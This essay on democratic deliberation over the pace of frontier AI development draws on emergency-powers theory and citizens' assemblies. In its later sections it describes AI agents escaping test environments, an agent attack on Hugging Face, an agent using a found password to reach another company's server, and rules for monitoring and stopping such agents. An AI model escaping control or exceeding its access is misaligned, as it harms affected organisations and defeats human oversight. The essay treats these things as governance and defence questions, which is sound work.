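Citizens chosen by lot to serve as the witness could not inspect a training run themselves, so they would depend on experts whom both the American and Chinese governments would also have to trust. Neither government would easily believe that members from the other country could speak freely. Landemore's own plan of August 2026 allowed several years for a global assembly. If developers won't slow down until a witness exists, the assembly has to form while they are still racing. A smaller assembly for the American companies would be quicker to set up and could be backed by law, but it would not affect the race with China.

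### Rivals, China and verification

Many critics think companies shouldn't wait for assurance. Häggström supports SURA, "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness". He argues that anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay it, whatever their rivals do. His argument is hard to rebut for anyone who shares his estimate of the danger. Amodei doesn't share that estimate, and writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

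OpenAI argues that shared rules are needed so that cautious companies don't fall behind, and says that pausing work on its most capable models in September came "at a real competitive cost". But Amodei notes that some useful forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult and would need government support. Competition law is one likely obstacle, since it generally forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back their products.

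Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Others object that even pacing AI development would give China the lead. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, summarises Amodei's reply that America is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to hold China back. Amodei supports three bills intended to hold China back.

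Lifland thinks this isn't enough. He estimates that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, much longer than America's lead. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, use the time to negotiate with China, and resume slowly if the talks failed. Amodei's plan relies on a lead that could shrink while America slows down, and Lifland's relies on China responding to a pause by negotiating instead of catching up. Landemore and Tang add that American companies and officials use the fear of China as their main argument against binding rules, so an agreement with Beijing would also make domestic regulation easier. The two governments have taken a small step by setting up a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

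Each country would have to be able to check that the others were following any agreement. A large training run needs many chips and a lot of electricity, which outsiders can partly observe. They could not observe a 14-day waiting period in the same way, because it changes only which model researchers use. A waiting period would work better for companies that already admit evaluators than for rival states. Lifland would prefer to cap the computing power that companies use for AI research. Inspectors might find that easier to measure, though they would still have to distinguish research from other work on the same chips.

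### Who should set the pace

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that Amodei's concern is genuine but objects to letting him design the remedy. Karpf, who has spent years analysing technology executives' manifestos, points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed slowing it, and that its proposals would require rivals to adopt practices it already had. He expects the company to revise them whenever they get in its way.

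Karpf criticizes the evaluators most sharply. Unlike the bank supervisors in Amodei's comparison, they don't have the force of government and heavy fines behind them. Karpf predicts that evaluators who earn a fifth as much as the staff around them will end up applying for jobs at Anthropic. He likens the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved the books of the energy company Enron before Enron collapsed.

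Amodei's November essay answers part of this objection. It proposes making evaluators compulsory and letting the government block internal training as well as releases. Mowshowitz quotes passages in which Amodei says that states should be free to pass stricter laws in most areas and that companies should remain liable for harm they carelessly cause. These rules would apply to Anthropic too, and some would cost it money.

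An episode in October supports Karpf's suspicion about details. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* describes a confidential draft bill from Anthropic that Politico had obtained. The draft would let the government block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that safety advocates thought this would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and that the company promised to change it. The November essay refers instead to "an unacceptable risk to the public".

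That phrase leaves open who decides what is unacceptable. Whether the threshold should be five, 50 or 500 deaths isn't a technical question, and a company that sells the models is badly placed to answer it. Karpf looks to government, citing the argument of Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, that the agency could already be much tougher on AI companies. This would give the decision to officials who can impose penalties, which Landemore and Tang's assembly could not do. But an agency could let a citizens' panel set the threshold, as under the licensing law described earlier.

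### What the polls show

Polls since 2023 suggest that most Americans would prefer or accept slower AI development. In July 2023, a YouGov poll for the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for regulation, found that 72% of voters wanted to slow AI down and 8% wanted to speed it up. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80% of adults wanted the government to keep rules on AI safety and data security even if that meant slower development. In AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (October 2026), 64% held that view, including majorities of both parties, and 8% thought development was too slow. The questions differ too much to show a trend.

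The results undermine any claim that companies are racing because the public wants them to. They also suggest that a limit on the speed of AI development would probably be popular, but they don't give anyone a mandate for a particular limit. A person who says AI is moving too fast may be worried about jobs, schoolwork or extinction, and a 14-day wait before a model can do research would address only the last of these. The AP-NORC figures can't show whether the same people would accept slower progress if it meant a later cure for a disease or a smaller lead over China. Gallup did mention a tradeoff in its question, but didn't specify how much slower development would be.

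Polls would be an especially risky way to measure the "strong public buy-in" that the October 2025 statement requires before a ban on superintelligence is lifted. If a majority in a survey were enough, the ban could lapse after a week of news about a medical breakthrough, before most respondents had heard the case for keeping it. Supporters of the condition could prevent this by specifying in advance that a citizens' assembly must examine the evidence before any vote to lift the ban.

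## Democratic deliberation in emergencies

A slower pace of AI development would give the public more time to deliberate. Emergencies take that time away, and governments often cite them as a reason to act without consulting the public. Political theorists have disagreed for a century about whether emergencies justify this.

### The case for suspending deliberation

The German jurist Carl Schmitt (1922), in *Political Theology*, defined the sovereign as whoever "decides on the exception", meaning a danger so extreme that ordinary law cannot deal with it. His argument has four steps:

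1. A general rule works only in normal conditions.
2. Nobody can list in advance what an extreme emergency will look like or what will end it.
3. So no rule can settle whether an emergency exists or how to respond.
4. Somebody has to decide both questions, and that person holds the real power in the state.

Schmitt thought a constitution can at most name who may act in an emergency. Article 48 of Germany's 1919 constitution let the president take emergency measures, although parliament could demand an end to them. By 1932, presidential decrees outnumbered parliament's laws by about ten to one. In 1933, the year Schmitt joined the Nazi party, Hitler's government used the article to suspend civil liberties.

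The third step supports the fourth less well than Schmitt believed. If no rule can define an emergency, somebody has to use judgement, but a parliament can do that as well as a president. One body can also decide that an emergency exists while another decides how to respond. Schmitt accepted that time limits and mutual controls make the question of sovereignty less important, but denied that they remove it.

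The American law professors Posner and Vermeule, in *Crisis Governance in the Administrative State* (2009), base their argument on how politicians behave. They compare the terrorist attacks of September 2001 with the financial crisis of 2008, and note that Congress gave the executive large new powers in both. They take from Schmitt the idea that legislatures "come too late", and explain it as a dilemma. Before a crisis, legislators don't know what to prepare for, and no party gains much by trying. Once one begins, the legislature has too many members and procedures to manage it. Legislators' only realistic option is to give the executive power and hope that it does well.

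Posner and Vermeule argue that laws passed in calmer times do little to constrain presidents in an emergency. After the Watergate scandal of the 1970s, Congress tried to restrain future presidents with statutes on war and national emergencies, but it soon lost the will to enforce them. Courts act even later, and the Supreme Court didn't rule on the merits of the president's counterterrorism powers until 2004. It ruled against the administration in 2006 and 2008 but didn't order anyone's release.

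Legislatures seem to have acted faster in these cases than the theory implies. Congress authorised military force a week after the 2001 attacks and within 45 days passed the Patriot Act, which widened surveillance. On 29 September 2008, the House of Representatives rejected the Treasury's request for $700 billion to buy troubled assets. Markets fell sharply, and four days later Congress passed a version with more conditions and oversight. Posner and Vermeule acknowledge that legislators pushed back substantially, but think this changed the executive's plans only slightly.

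The pandemic offers a broader test, because American state legislatures had also given governors emergency powers. *State Legislative Capacity During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Postell, 2022) examines their attempts to take some of that power back. Pennsylvania's legislature put the question to voters, who decided in May 2021, 14 months after the emergency began, that a governor's emergency declaration should lapse after 21 days unless legislators extended it. The 'executives act and legislatures follow' account describes the first weeks of a crisis better than its second year. But Lawfare's *The Executive Unbound, Pandemic Edition*, which revisits the theory, concedes that crisis powers can spill over beyond an often ambiguous "crisis period", and the 14-month delay in Pennsylvania illustrates that danger.

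### Thinking before the emergency

Elaine Scarry, a social theorist at Harvard, denies that people must choose between deliberation and fast action. Her 2011 book *Thinking in an Emergency* relies on three premises: that people can deliberate before an emergency, that they can turn their conclusions into habits, procedures and laws, and that they can follow these quickly when the emergency comes. If all three are true, a fast response can carry out a judgement that people took months to reach.

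Honig (2014), in *Three Models of Emergency Politics*, describes several of Scarry's practical examples, including communities in Saskatchewan, Canada, that sign contracts to help one another in floods, fires and droughts. The contracts specify who brings which tools, such as shovels or rope, so that people don't all bring the same one. In an interview with Johnson of the *Boston Review*, Scarry compares such preparation to that of a surgeon who has rehearsed nine of the ten things an operation requires and is therefore free to think about the tenth.

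Scarry applies the same reasoning to war. The US constitution gives Congress the power to declare war, which deliberately slows the decision. Hadfield (2011), reviewing the book in *Thinking in an Emergency*, quotes her view that every peacetime debate in Congress is "a rehearsal" for that decision. Scarry complains that nuclear weapons have led presidents to bypass this safeguard, although using the weapons could kill tens of millions of people.

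Schmitt's second step is the obvious objection, since people can prepare only for what they foresee. Old preparations may also fit new emergencies badly. In 2008 the Federal Reserve had to rely on a statute from 1932. Scarry's best answer is the example of the 1995 earthquake in Kobe, Japan, where neighbourhood associations helped with the rescue although they hadn't practised for earthquakes. They had swept streets, maintained street lights and looked after children and old people. Their habits of working together apparently carried over to clearing rubble, though the example doesn't show how much the associations added to the work of professional rescuers.

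Preparation can also be thoughtful without being democratic. The United States built huge shelters for its president and Congress without asking the public. Scarry points out that the president would still need ordinary drivers to clear the road to get there, and nobody has asked them to agree to that. Swiss law, by contrast, requires a place in a fallout shelter for every resident, and voters backed the system in a 2003 referendum.

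### Ordinary politics within emergencies

Scarry puts most of the deliberation before the emergency. Two other theorists argue that democratic politics can continue during it.

Honig (2009), in *Emergency Politics*, accepts Schmitt's premise that law cannot apply itself and that somebody has to decide. But officials make such decisions every day when they interpret a rule or choose whether to enforce it, so the need for them isn't peculiar to emergencies. An emergency decree also depends on people being willing to accept it. Citizens and officials can therefore influence events by the same means as in normal times.

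Honig's main example is Louis Post, an official at the US Department of Labor during the red scare that followed the First World War. The Justice Department had arrested thousands of immigrants as suspected radicals and wanted to deport them. Post insisted on evidence and fair procedure, and cancelled well over a thousand deportation warrants. Congress investigated him, but he kept his job. The example shows that resistance was possible but doesn't show that it was likely, and the officials who ordered the arrests had also used their discretion.

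In another of Honig's cases, the US government largely ignored AIDS as it spread in the 1980s. The activist group ACT UP used protests to demand treatment and research. A theory that deals only with governments exaggerating emergencies to gain power doesn't help people whose government ignores a real one.

In *States of Emergency in Liberal Democracies* (2009), Lazar focuses more on how to judge those in power, and argues that leaders must answer to the same standards in an emergency as before it, even when those standards permit more drastic action. Governments limit rights for the sake of order every day, for instance when they imprison criminals, and an emergency gives order more weight without reducing the weight of rights. Schmitt's followers claim instead that moral and legal rules stop applying in an emergency, but then a leader could not break them and nobody could hold the leader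 to account.

Lazar identifies emergencies by two main marks, urgency and scale. A threat is urgent when it is too pressing for the years that lawmaking normally takes. Scale determines whose emergency it is. A heart attack is an emergency for the patient, but it becomes one for the state if a power failure closes all the hospitals. Neither mark has a precise boundary, but Lazar doesn't think a sovereign has to draw one. People also disagree about what equality means, and they settle that disagreement through ordinary politics.

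A threat can remain urgent for years, as cancer can. But the longer it lasts, the more chance a government has to pass well-considered laws, which is why Lazar favours time limits on emergency powers.

### Who may declare an emergency, and for how long

*The Law of the Exception* (Ferejohn and Pasquino, 2004) looks to ancient Rome for a way to limit such powers. Anyone who would gain power from an emergency has a reason to claim there is one, so the body that declares it should be different from the one that uses the powers. In Rome the Senate could propose a dictator, and one of the two consuls, the chief executives, then appointed one. A consul could not choose himself, so he had good reason to resist the proposal unless the danger was real. The dictator served for at most six months.

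According to *The Emergency Constitution* (Ackerman, 2004), Rome appointed about 90 dictators in 300 years and none broke the time limit. But modern governments rarely separate the power to declare an emergency from the power to govern during one as cleanly as Rome did. In a parliamentary system, the party that runs the executive usually controls the vote on whether an emergency exists. Israel's parliament can renew an emergency by a simple majority for up to a year at a time, with no limit on the number of renewals, and the country has been in a state of emergency since 1948.

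Ackerman, a law professor at Yale, proposes a "supermajoritarian escalator" to solve this problem. He had terrorism in mind. After an attack, he thinks, a government needs to reassure the public and prevent a second strike, and may have to detain people on less evidence than usual. It should be able to use these emergency powers at once, but each extension should require a larger majority in the legislature, so that continuing gets harder and harder. The table applies the rule to a legislature of 100 members who all vote.

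| Stage of the emergency | Votes needed to continue | Smallest number who can end it |
|---|---|---|
| First week, or two at most if the legislature isn't sitting | None; the executive acts alone | None |
| Next two months (Ackerman also allows three) | 51 | 50 |
| Next two months | 60 | 41 |
| Next two months | 70 | 31 |
| Each two months after that | 80 | 21 |

Suppose 79 members support the emergency throughout. It passes the first three votes and fails the fourth, so it ends after six months and a week. The government can't declare a new one the next day. The threshold comes down as slowly as it went up, so a new emergency would need 80 votes at first, 70 after two months, 60 after four and a simple majority after six.

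Ackerman expects the rule to change behaviour long before the last vote. A president who will soon need the opposition's support has a reason to use the powers sparingly. Legislators can vote for the state of emergency when the public is frightened and against it later without looking weak. To judge whether the state of emergency is still necessary, they need information that the executive may want to hide. Ackerman would therefore give opposition parties most of the seats on the committees that oversee it, with immediate access to all documents.

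Tribe and Gudridge (2004), in *The Anti-Emergency Constitution*, reject the whole idea of separate rules for dangerous times, which they place within a "season for talk of leaving the Constitution behind". Ackerman's plan also has a practical weakness, because it relies on an ordinary statute that a simple majority in Congress could repeal just when it began to matter. He suggests a statute because he thinks an amendment to the US constitution has no chance.

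Much also depends on whether a supermajority rule counts all members or only those who vote. Britain's Coronavirus Act of March 2020 gave ministers temporary powers that the House of Commons reviewed every six months. In September 2020, MPs voted 330 to 24 to keep them, which was 93% of the votes but only 51% of all 650 MPs. In March 2021 they voted 484 to 76, or 86% of the votes and 74% of MPs. A rule requiring the approval of 80% of all MPs would have ended the powers on both occasions, even though more than 80% of those voting chose to keep them.

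### Deliberation during the pandemic

Governments ordered the first lockdowns within days, with little or no input from citizens chosen by lot. The pandemic also interrupted assemblies that had already begun. Ireland's assembly on gender equality, with 99 members and a chair, stopped in March 2020, resumed online in October and finished in April 2021. Voters rejected two constitutional amendments on its subject in 2024. Climate Assembly UK, which had 108 members, moved its last sessions online and lost only about two months. Nobody seems to have a full count of cancelled assemblies, partly because databases mostly record those that took place.

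A few organisers held new deliberations on the emergency itself. In May 2020 the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies data and AI, worked with partners to bring 28 people together online for three weeks. They discussed how technology, such as a contact-tracing app, could help Britain leave lockdown. Participants wanted public evidence that an app worked, independent review, clear limits on the use of data, and protection for vulnerable groups.

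The deliberation was fast enough to inform a decision, because the government was still testing its first app on the Isle of Wight. It abandoned that app on 18 June, mainly because the app worked badly on iPhones, and launched a different one in September. There is no sign that the deliberation changed the decision. A group of 28 is also too small to represent a country well.

France involved its citizens later. President Macron announced in November 2020 that a citizens' group would follow the vaccination campaign, but its 35 members, drawn by lot, first met on 16 January 2021, after the campaign had started on 27 December. By then the government had followed its health authority's advice and decided which groups would get the vaccine first. Members could still comment on how the campaign was going and why some people distrusted it, but they came too late to advise on who should be vaccinated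 first, the question that most needed a judgement about values.

The German state of Baden-Württemberg consulted residents more continuously. From December 2020, around 50 randomly chosen residents met online about once a month to discuss its pandemic policy. However, the group could only advise, and it first met nine months after the state began making emergency rules.

Other assemblies dealt with recovery. In early 2021, for example, Bristol's council asked 60 residents how the city should rebuild after the pandemic. Recovery planning is better suited to a slower process, since a city can spend months on it without putting anyone at immediate risk. The cases suggest that online deliberation can run in a few weeks during an emergency, but they offer little evidence that it influenced the urgent decisions.

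### Declaring a climate emergency

Climate change raises a different difficulty, because it is urgent but will last for decades. Some people have concluded that democracy is too slow for it. In 2010 the scientist James Lovelock suggested that it might be necessary to "put democracy on hold for a while". Honig notes that even progressives have called for "climate czars", officials with the power to act quickly and decisively.

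Most deliberative democrats reject that conclusion. Rebecca Willis, Nicole Curato and Graham Smith, in *Deliberative Democracy and the Climate Crisis* (2022), argue that climate action needs more deliberation because elected politicians tend to favour short-term interests. People who share this view find it harder to decide whether to call climate change an emergency.

Supporters of the emergency label want to interrupt complacency without suspending democracy. Honig cites Adam Bandt, later the leader of the Australian Greens, who wrote in 2009 that an emergency requires people to suspend "business as usual", by which he meant their disengagement from politics. Bandt sees an emergency plan as a way to reach safety that citizens can help to design. The protest movement Extinction Rebellion demands that governments declare an emergency and then follow the decisions of a citizens' assembly.

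The main worry about the label "climate emergency" is that other people will use it differently. The geographer Mike Hulme warned in *Climate Emergency Politics Is Dangerous* (2019) that the label can make a single goal override everything else. People would still disagree about who should pay for cutting emissions or where to build wind turbines, but a government could present their objections as attempts to delay action. If the emergency lasts until 2050, any special powers that come with it might last that long too.

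So far the declarations have mostly been symbolic. Oxford's council declared a climate emergency in January 2019, which led to an assembly of about 50 residents that autumn. Parliament, however, set its climate target without consulting an assembly. The House of Commons declared an emergency on 1 May 2019, and a legal target of net zero emissions by 2050 took effect eight weeks later, on 27 June. Climate Assembly UK first met in January 2020, to discuss how to reach that target.

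### Whether frontier AI is an emergency

All these theories predate frontier AI, so applying them to it requires inference. An emergency is usually sudden, limited in time and easy to recognise. Even the attack on Hugging Face, which was sudden and brief, didn't fully fit this description, because OpenAI didn't recognise its own agents' part in it at first.

AI development as a whole also lacks the other two. It may well meet Lazar's test of scale, since the heads of the leading companies have warned of catastrophe. But capabilities grow continuously, and no single month marks the start of the danger. More time has passed since the open letter of March 2023 than the EU took to pass its AI Act. By Lazar's reasoning, a threat that lasts this long calls for ordinary legislation, even if it is urgent throughout.

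That reasoning could fail if a long, gradual development ended in a sudden crisis. Recursive self-improvement, for example, might change the situation within weeks. The final stage would then be an emergency, and the years before it would be the time to prepare as Scarry recommends.

A developer that says competition leaves no time to consult the public helped create that competition, and it keeps control of the decision if people accept the claim. Rome's rule against appointing oneself dictator prevented this conflict of interest. The developer's claim may still be true, but under Ferejohn and Pasquino's principle, someone else would have to confirm the emergency, such as a regulator or a parliamentary committee that gained no powers by doing so.

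An emergency declaration could justify opposite policies. One government might order developers to stop training large models after an accident, while another might exempt them from safety tests to stay ahead of China. Ackerman's escalator would suit the second case better, because the tests would return unless legislators kept voting to suspend them. In the first case, 21 legislators out of 100 could end the ban after six months by voting against renewal, whether or not the danger had passed.

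A citizens' assembly could inform those votes if it began on the day of the declaration. A 90-day process would report about a month before the vote that requires 70%. An average process takes about 200 days, so it would report about ten days after the first vote that requires 80%.

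## Deliberating before and after the fast decision

A citizens' assembly convened during an emergency will almost always miss the first response. One proposal therefore leaves the fast decision to specialists and officials. The public sets limits beforehand and judges afterwards whether the people who acted kept to them. This divides the work into four tasks:

- Stating values. An assembly decides what society wants from AI and how much risk it will bear to get it. This is rarely urgent, so the assembly can take its time. France's climate convention did similar work when it turned an emissions target into proposals its members thought fair.
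- Diagnosing an incident. Specialists find out what went wrong. They have to work fast and need knowledge that most citizens lack, and sharing the details widely could help attackers.
- Choosing an emergency response. Officials or company staff act, within bounds that an assembly set in advance.
- Reviewing conduct. An assembly judges whether those people stayed within the bounds and met accepted standards.

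Ovadya and colleagues make a similar distinction. They wouldn't want lay people to make technical decisions, just as they wouldn't want them to diagnose patients, but they think a public process could plausibly decide which safety thresholds a model must meet before release.

Values and diagnosis are harder to separate than the list suggests. An engineer who reports a 2% chance that an AI agent has escaped its test environment has made a diagnosis. Whether 2% is enough to stop work depends on how bad each possible mistake would be. If stopping costs *C*, and an escape that nobody stops costs *H*, staff should stop when the probability *p* of an escape satisfies

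$$pH > C, \quad\text{or}\quad p > \frac{C}{H}$$

Suppose an assembly judges an unstopped escape to be 200 times as bad as a needless stoppage. Staff should then stop whenever engineers put the chance of an escape above 0.5%. If stopping would prevent only half the harm, the threshold doubles to 1%.

The people who set the limits shouldn't also conduct the review, because if their rule was bad, they would have a reason to blame the staff who followed it. A newly drawn group of citizens wouldn't have that reason.

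### Rules that staff can apply in minutes

Staff need limits they can apply without much interpretation. A useful form is "if a test shows X, do Y until Z". Holden Karnofsky, who has long worked on AI risk, called the first two parts "if-then commitments" in a 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment. Developers' safety policies already contain some of these commitments.

Trading halts on American stock exchanges combine a fast decision with deliberation before and after it. If the S&P 500 share index falls 7% below the previous day's close, the exchanges normally halt trading for 15 minutes. This happened four times in March 2020, and nobody had to debate whether to halt. Regulators had deliberated between crises, introducing such halts after the crash of 1987 and revising them after a sudden fall in 2010.

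The conditions for ending a pause matter as much as the conditions for starting one. After OpenAI slowed work on Astra, for example, it alone judged when to speed up again. A public rule could specify what evidence is needed to end a pause and who checks it.

Someone also has to turn a public's wishes into tests. The AI & Democracy Foundation's *Adoption* describes a project to do this for formal safety specifications, which are requirements precise enough to check mathematically. ARIA, a British government research funder, supports the project. Frazier recommends that laws focus on outcomes more than on features of today's models. A rule about breaking into networks will probably outlast one about a model's parameter count.

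Every rule needs a default for when nobody acts. A train's dead-man's handle, for example, applies the brakes if the driver lets go. A developer gains by delaying the decision if its AI model keeps running by default, but by producing evidence quickly if the model stops by default. Stopping isn't always safer, though, since a hospital may rely on the model to defend its network.

One way to choose is to ask which mistake people could undo. SayIt's *2026-08-29 Platform Originals* (2026), a transcript of a discussion with Audrey Tang, recommends in a heading experimenting freely where results are reversible and strengthening testing, accountability and institutional limits where they are not.

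### A panel on call

Some questions fall outside the rules but can wait a few days. A trained standing panel could answer them, because recalling it skips recruitment and most of the learning. Frazier's proposed council of 100 is close to such a panel, because a federal agency could recall its trained members. Frazier sets no deadline for reconvening, but a panel meant for incidents would need one, perhaps three days.

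Suppose at least 25 of the 100 members must attend, and each has a 40% chance of being free at three days' notice. The chance of getting too few is below one in 1,000. If each member's chance of being free falls to 30%, the chance of getting too few rises to about 11%. A public holiday would also make many members unavailable at once. Members who can come at short notice differ from those who can't, so organisers would have to pay for childcare and lost wages, then pick a balanced group from those who were free.

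In a weekend, a panel can choose among options that specialists have prepared, such as ending a pause, ending it with conditions or extending it by 30 days, but it can't write a policy. *Addressing the Limitations of Election and Sortition With Jury-Based Deliberative Democracy* (2025) proposes a similar division of labour, in which large juries drawn by lot choose among bills and appointees that elected legislators put forward. It recommends short-term juries over other bodies drawn by lot because those bodies risk becoming polarised, insular and corrupt, as legislatures can.

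That danger is serious here, because AI companies would have two years to court the same 100 people. Shorter terms would reduce it, but three months of briefing is a lot for a member who serves only six. A sensible compromise is to keep a standing panel for urgent questions and draw a new jury for each review, when there is time to brief one.

### Guidance from judged cases

Even a carefully written rule contains words that need interpreting. If a rule refers to an agent that has "left its test environment", for example, it may be unclear whether this includes an agent that finds a password in a public file and uses it to read another company's server. Courts settle such questions partly by precedent, and the AI & Democracy Foundation is exploring the same method in its project "Case Law for AI". People deliberate about particular cases, and their judgements guide how developers train AI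 systems and how those systems respond.

Researchers at the University of Washington have developed a related method, described in *Case Repositories* (Feng, Chen and colleagues). They argue on their project page that high-level guidelines alone can't give AI a policy that the public accepts and that people can apply and audit. Their method starts with a small set of cases drawn from online discussions. Experts identify the details that would change the answer, a language model writes variations, and members of the public judge them. In one variation on the password case, the agent might report the password instead of using it, and in another, the server might hold medical records.

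*Case Law Grounding* (2023) describes how to apply such a collection. Software retrieves past cases that resemble the new one, decision-makers mark those that are genuine precedents, and the software infers a judgement from them. In the paper's tests, this method was more accurate than written guidelines alone, by 16 to 23 percentage points when people led the process and by 21 to 33 points when language models did. Results were also better when the chosen precedents were binding.

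The method suits work such as content moderation, where similar cases arise constantly. Escapes by AI agents are much rarer, so a panel would have to judge mostly invented cases, which may lack whatever makes real ones difficult.

Cases can also improve the rules. *PolicyCraft* (Kuo, Chen and colleagues, 2024) presents a system where people discuss and vote on concrete cases while they draft a policy. Two people who want the same outcome in every case disagree only about wording, but redrafting won't help if they want different outcomes.

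A single panel may misjudge what the wider public would think. Courts in some civil-law countries handle a similar problem through *jurisprudence constante*, giving little weight to one ruling but a great deal to a long series of consistent rulings. A developer could treat one panel's verdict as guidance and three matching verdicts as binding. If each panel had a one-in-five chance of getting the public's view wrong, the chance that three independent panels would all get it wrong is less than 1%. That chance would be higher if the panels shared a misleading briefing, because their errors would no longer be independent.

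### Review with consequences

A review works best if it starts automatically, uses evidence that the company didn't select, and has consequences that everyone knows beforehand. Frazier notes that observers think Meta's Oversight Board often chooses cases because they are in the news. Random selection would also reach decisions that weren't in the news. If reviewers randomly examined one in ten of a developer's decisions under the rules, a developer that broke the rules ten times would have a 65% chance of having at least one violation reviewed.

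Air-accident investigation is a model for gathering the evidence. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes independently, and the Department of Transportation must answer its recommendations within 90 days. Litigants can't use the board's reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages, which keeps the investigation of causes separate from disputes over liability.

A citizens' jury could start from such findings and ask whether staff did what the rule required, given what they knew at the time. Judging staff with hindsight would make almost every failure look negligent and lead them to hide close calls. The five weeks between OpenAI's admission in July and METR's report would have been about long enough to recruit a jury.

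The consequence could be a longer pause, a fine or the loss of permission to run certain tests without supervision. Landemore suggests international penalties for those who reject a global AI constitution, including exclusion from joint safety research and from preferential supplies of chips. Domestic penalties need a basis in contract or statute. *Deliberation in legal texts* (Smith, Redman and Thorburn, 2026) collects the clauses that give existing deliberative processes binding force, which would save drafters some work.

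### Three hard cases

The table gives a possible rule for each of three decisions. An assembly might choose different terms.

| Decision | If | Then | Until |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous agents may have escaped | Staff cannot rule out an escape within 30 minutes of an alert | Stop the agents, keep the records and warn anyone affected | Outside evaluators confirm the cause and the repair |
| Releasing a model with strong cyber abilities | The model breaks into a well-defended test network unaided | Give access only to approved defenders | Defenders have had 90 days to fix flaws, and outside testers find the safeguards adequate |
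| Using a model to build its successor | Evaluators cannot rule out that it would double the speed of AI research | Keep it out of that research | Evaluators confirm that people can still monitor its work, and the panel agrees |

When agents escape, the developer's on-duty engineers and the security staff of any organisation under attack respond in the first hour, without the panel. Under the public rule, the engineers can stop the agents without an executive's approval, may not wait because of lost revenue, and must warn the victim. They still have to decide which agents to stop and how much to publish while others could copy the attack.

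This rule would have done little to limit the attack on Hugging Face, which had peaked days before OpenAI's alert. The public would also have to require monitoring that works, which could be tested, for instance, by having outsiders stage escapes without warning to see how soon staff notice.

When a test shows that a model is dangerously good at hacking, the first hour is calmer, provided the model is secure. Safety staff restrict access inside the company and inform the government's cybersecurity agency. The model then stays off general sale by default, so nobody has to argue for withholding it. Under the public rule, defenders get access first, as they did when Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview, and the developer can't end the restriction alone.

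Who counts as a defender is still undecided. A power company clearly does, but a security firm that also sells hacking tools to governments may not. Judged cases could help settle this. The rule also works less well if a rival releases an equally capable model, because attackers could use that model while many defenders still waited for this one. An assembly could write an exception for this, but an outside evaluator should confirm that the exception applies, since the developer would profit from it.

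Deciding whether to permit a company to build a successor is urgent only if a company makes it so by racing. In the first hour, administrators simply withhold the new model from the research team. The rule requires the company to show that the work is safe, so critics don't have to show that it is dangerous. A panel could spend weeks on its answer, which makes this the best of the three cases for public involvement.

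Measuring how much progress has sped up is the difficult part. METR's estimate for Anthropic was too uncertain to show whether the speedup had passed a twofold threshold. The outcome would therefore depend on the words "cannot rule out" in the table, and an assembly should choose them deliberately. "Help" is also a matter of degree, because models already write much of the developers' code. The panel could grant permission in stages, first for writing code that people check, then for designing experiments, and only later for running them unsupervised.

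### Gaps and pressure

People write rules for dangers they can imagine. A general instruction to stop and recall the panel after any serious unexplained harm would cover some of the dangers they miss, and judged cases would give staff examples to reason from. But the instruction leaves much of the judgement to staff, who have to recognise that something serious has happened. Scarry's surgeon is free to think about the one unrehearsed step, and staff can follow that model only if they have rehearsed the other steps.

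People can also override clear thresholds when a deadline is close. On 27 January 1986, engineers at the company that made the space shuttle's boosters advised against launching below 53°F, the lowest temperature in their flight experience. The forecast was much colder. NASA officials challenged the advice, and the engineers in effect had to prove that the launch was unsafe. The company's managers overruled them, and *Challenger* broke apart the next morning, killing seven people.

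As safeguards, developers can choose the test and the pass mark before they see the result, treat an unclear result as a failure, and let someone outside the company read the result. Having the public set the limits would also ease Landemore and Tang's worry about evaluators who apply a company's own thresholds. But treating unclear results as failures would produce more false alarms, and after several needless pauses a company would press hard to loosen the rules.

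### Secret and dangerous information

Some evidence can't safely be shared with 100 members of the public. Details of an unrepaired software flaw would help attackers. Research methods would help competitors, which is the reason Anthropic gave for redacting METR's assessment. A panel can often do without such details. To decide whether to extend a pause, for example, it needs to know how many networks are exposed and how long repairs will take, but not how the attack works.

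When a panel does need secret information, the grand jury is a precedent. An American federal grand jury has 16 to 23 citizens, who can sit for 18 months and must keep what they hear secret. But they hear mainly from the prosecutor, and in 2010 federal grand juries refused to indict in only 11 of about 162,000 cases, partly because prosecutors drop many weak cases beforehand. Even so, a panel that heard only a developer's summary would probably agree with the developer most of the time.

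British courts partly address this problem with special advocates, security-cleared lawyers who examine secret evidence on behalf of someone who may not see it. A panel could have an advocate with full access and a duty to argue against the company. But special advocates generally can't discuss the secret evidence with the people they represent, so panel members might never learn what they should have asked.

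People outside the room would have even less information to judge by. In a Japanese television interview, summarised in SayIt's *2026-09-21 BS-TBS Hōdō 1930 Interview Summary* (2026), Tang argues that checks on AI must be thoroughly open and that what AI does must be verifiable. A secret hearing does not meet that standard. Publishing the evidence after engineers had repaired a flaw would let a later jury check the panel's work, but evidence containing instructions for a biological weapon would never be safe to publish.

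### Harm that nobody can undo

A review can't reverse a mistake, though it can prevent the next one. After a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people, the American regulator let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on its software. That December, the regulator's own analysis estimated that the design could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime if nobody fixed it. A second aircraft crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 157. Indonesia's investigators published their final report on the first crash that October, seven months after the second.

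A default rule that grounded the model after the first crash, until Boeing had fixed the software, might have saved the second aircraft because it would not have depended on the final report. Better reviewers would not have saved it. Tang likewise gives priority to preventing irreversible damage from AI, which would be "very bad indeed" whether or not it caused extinction.

The public therefore has to rely on permission beforehand for irreversible decisions, such as publishing a powerful model for anyone to download. Where society can survive and correct mistakes, it can use looser rules and review decisions afterwards. But an assembly would have to sort decisions into these two groups before seeing the results, and it would sometimes be wrong. For example, it might classify a test in a closed environment as reversible, and the agents might then escape.
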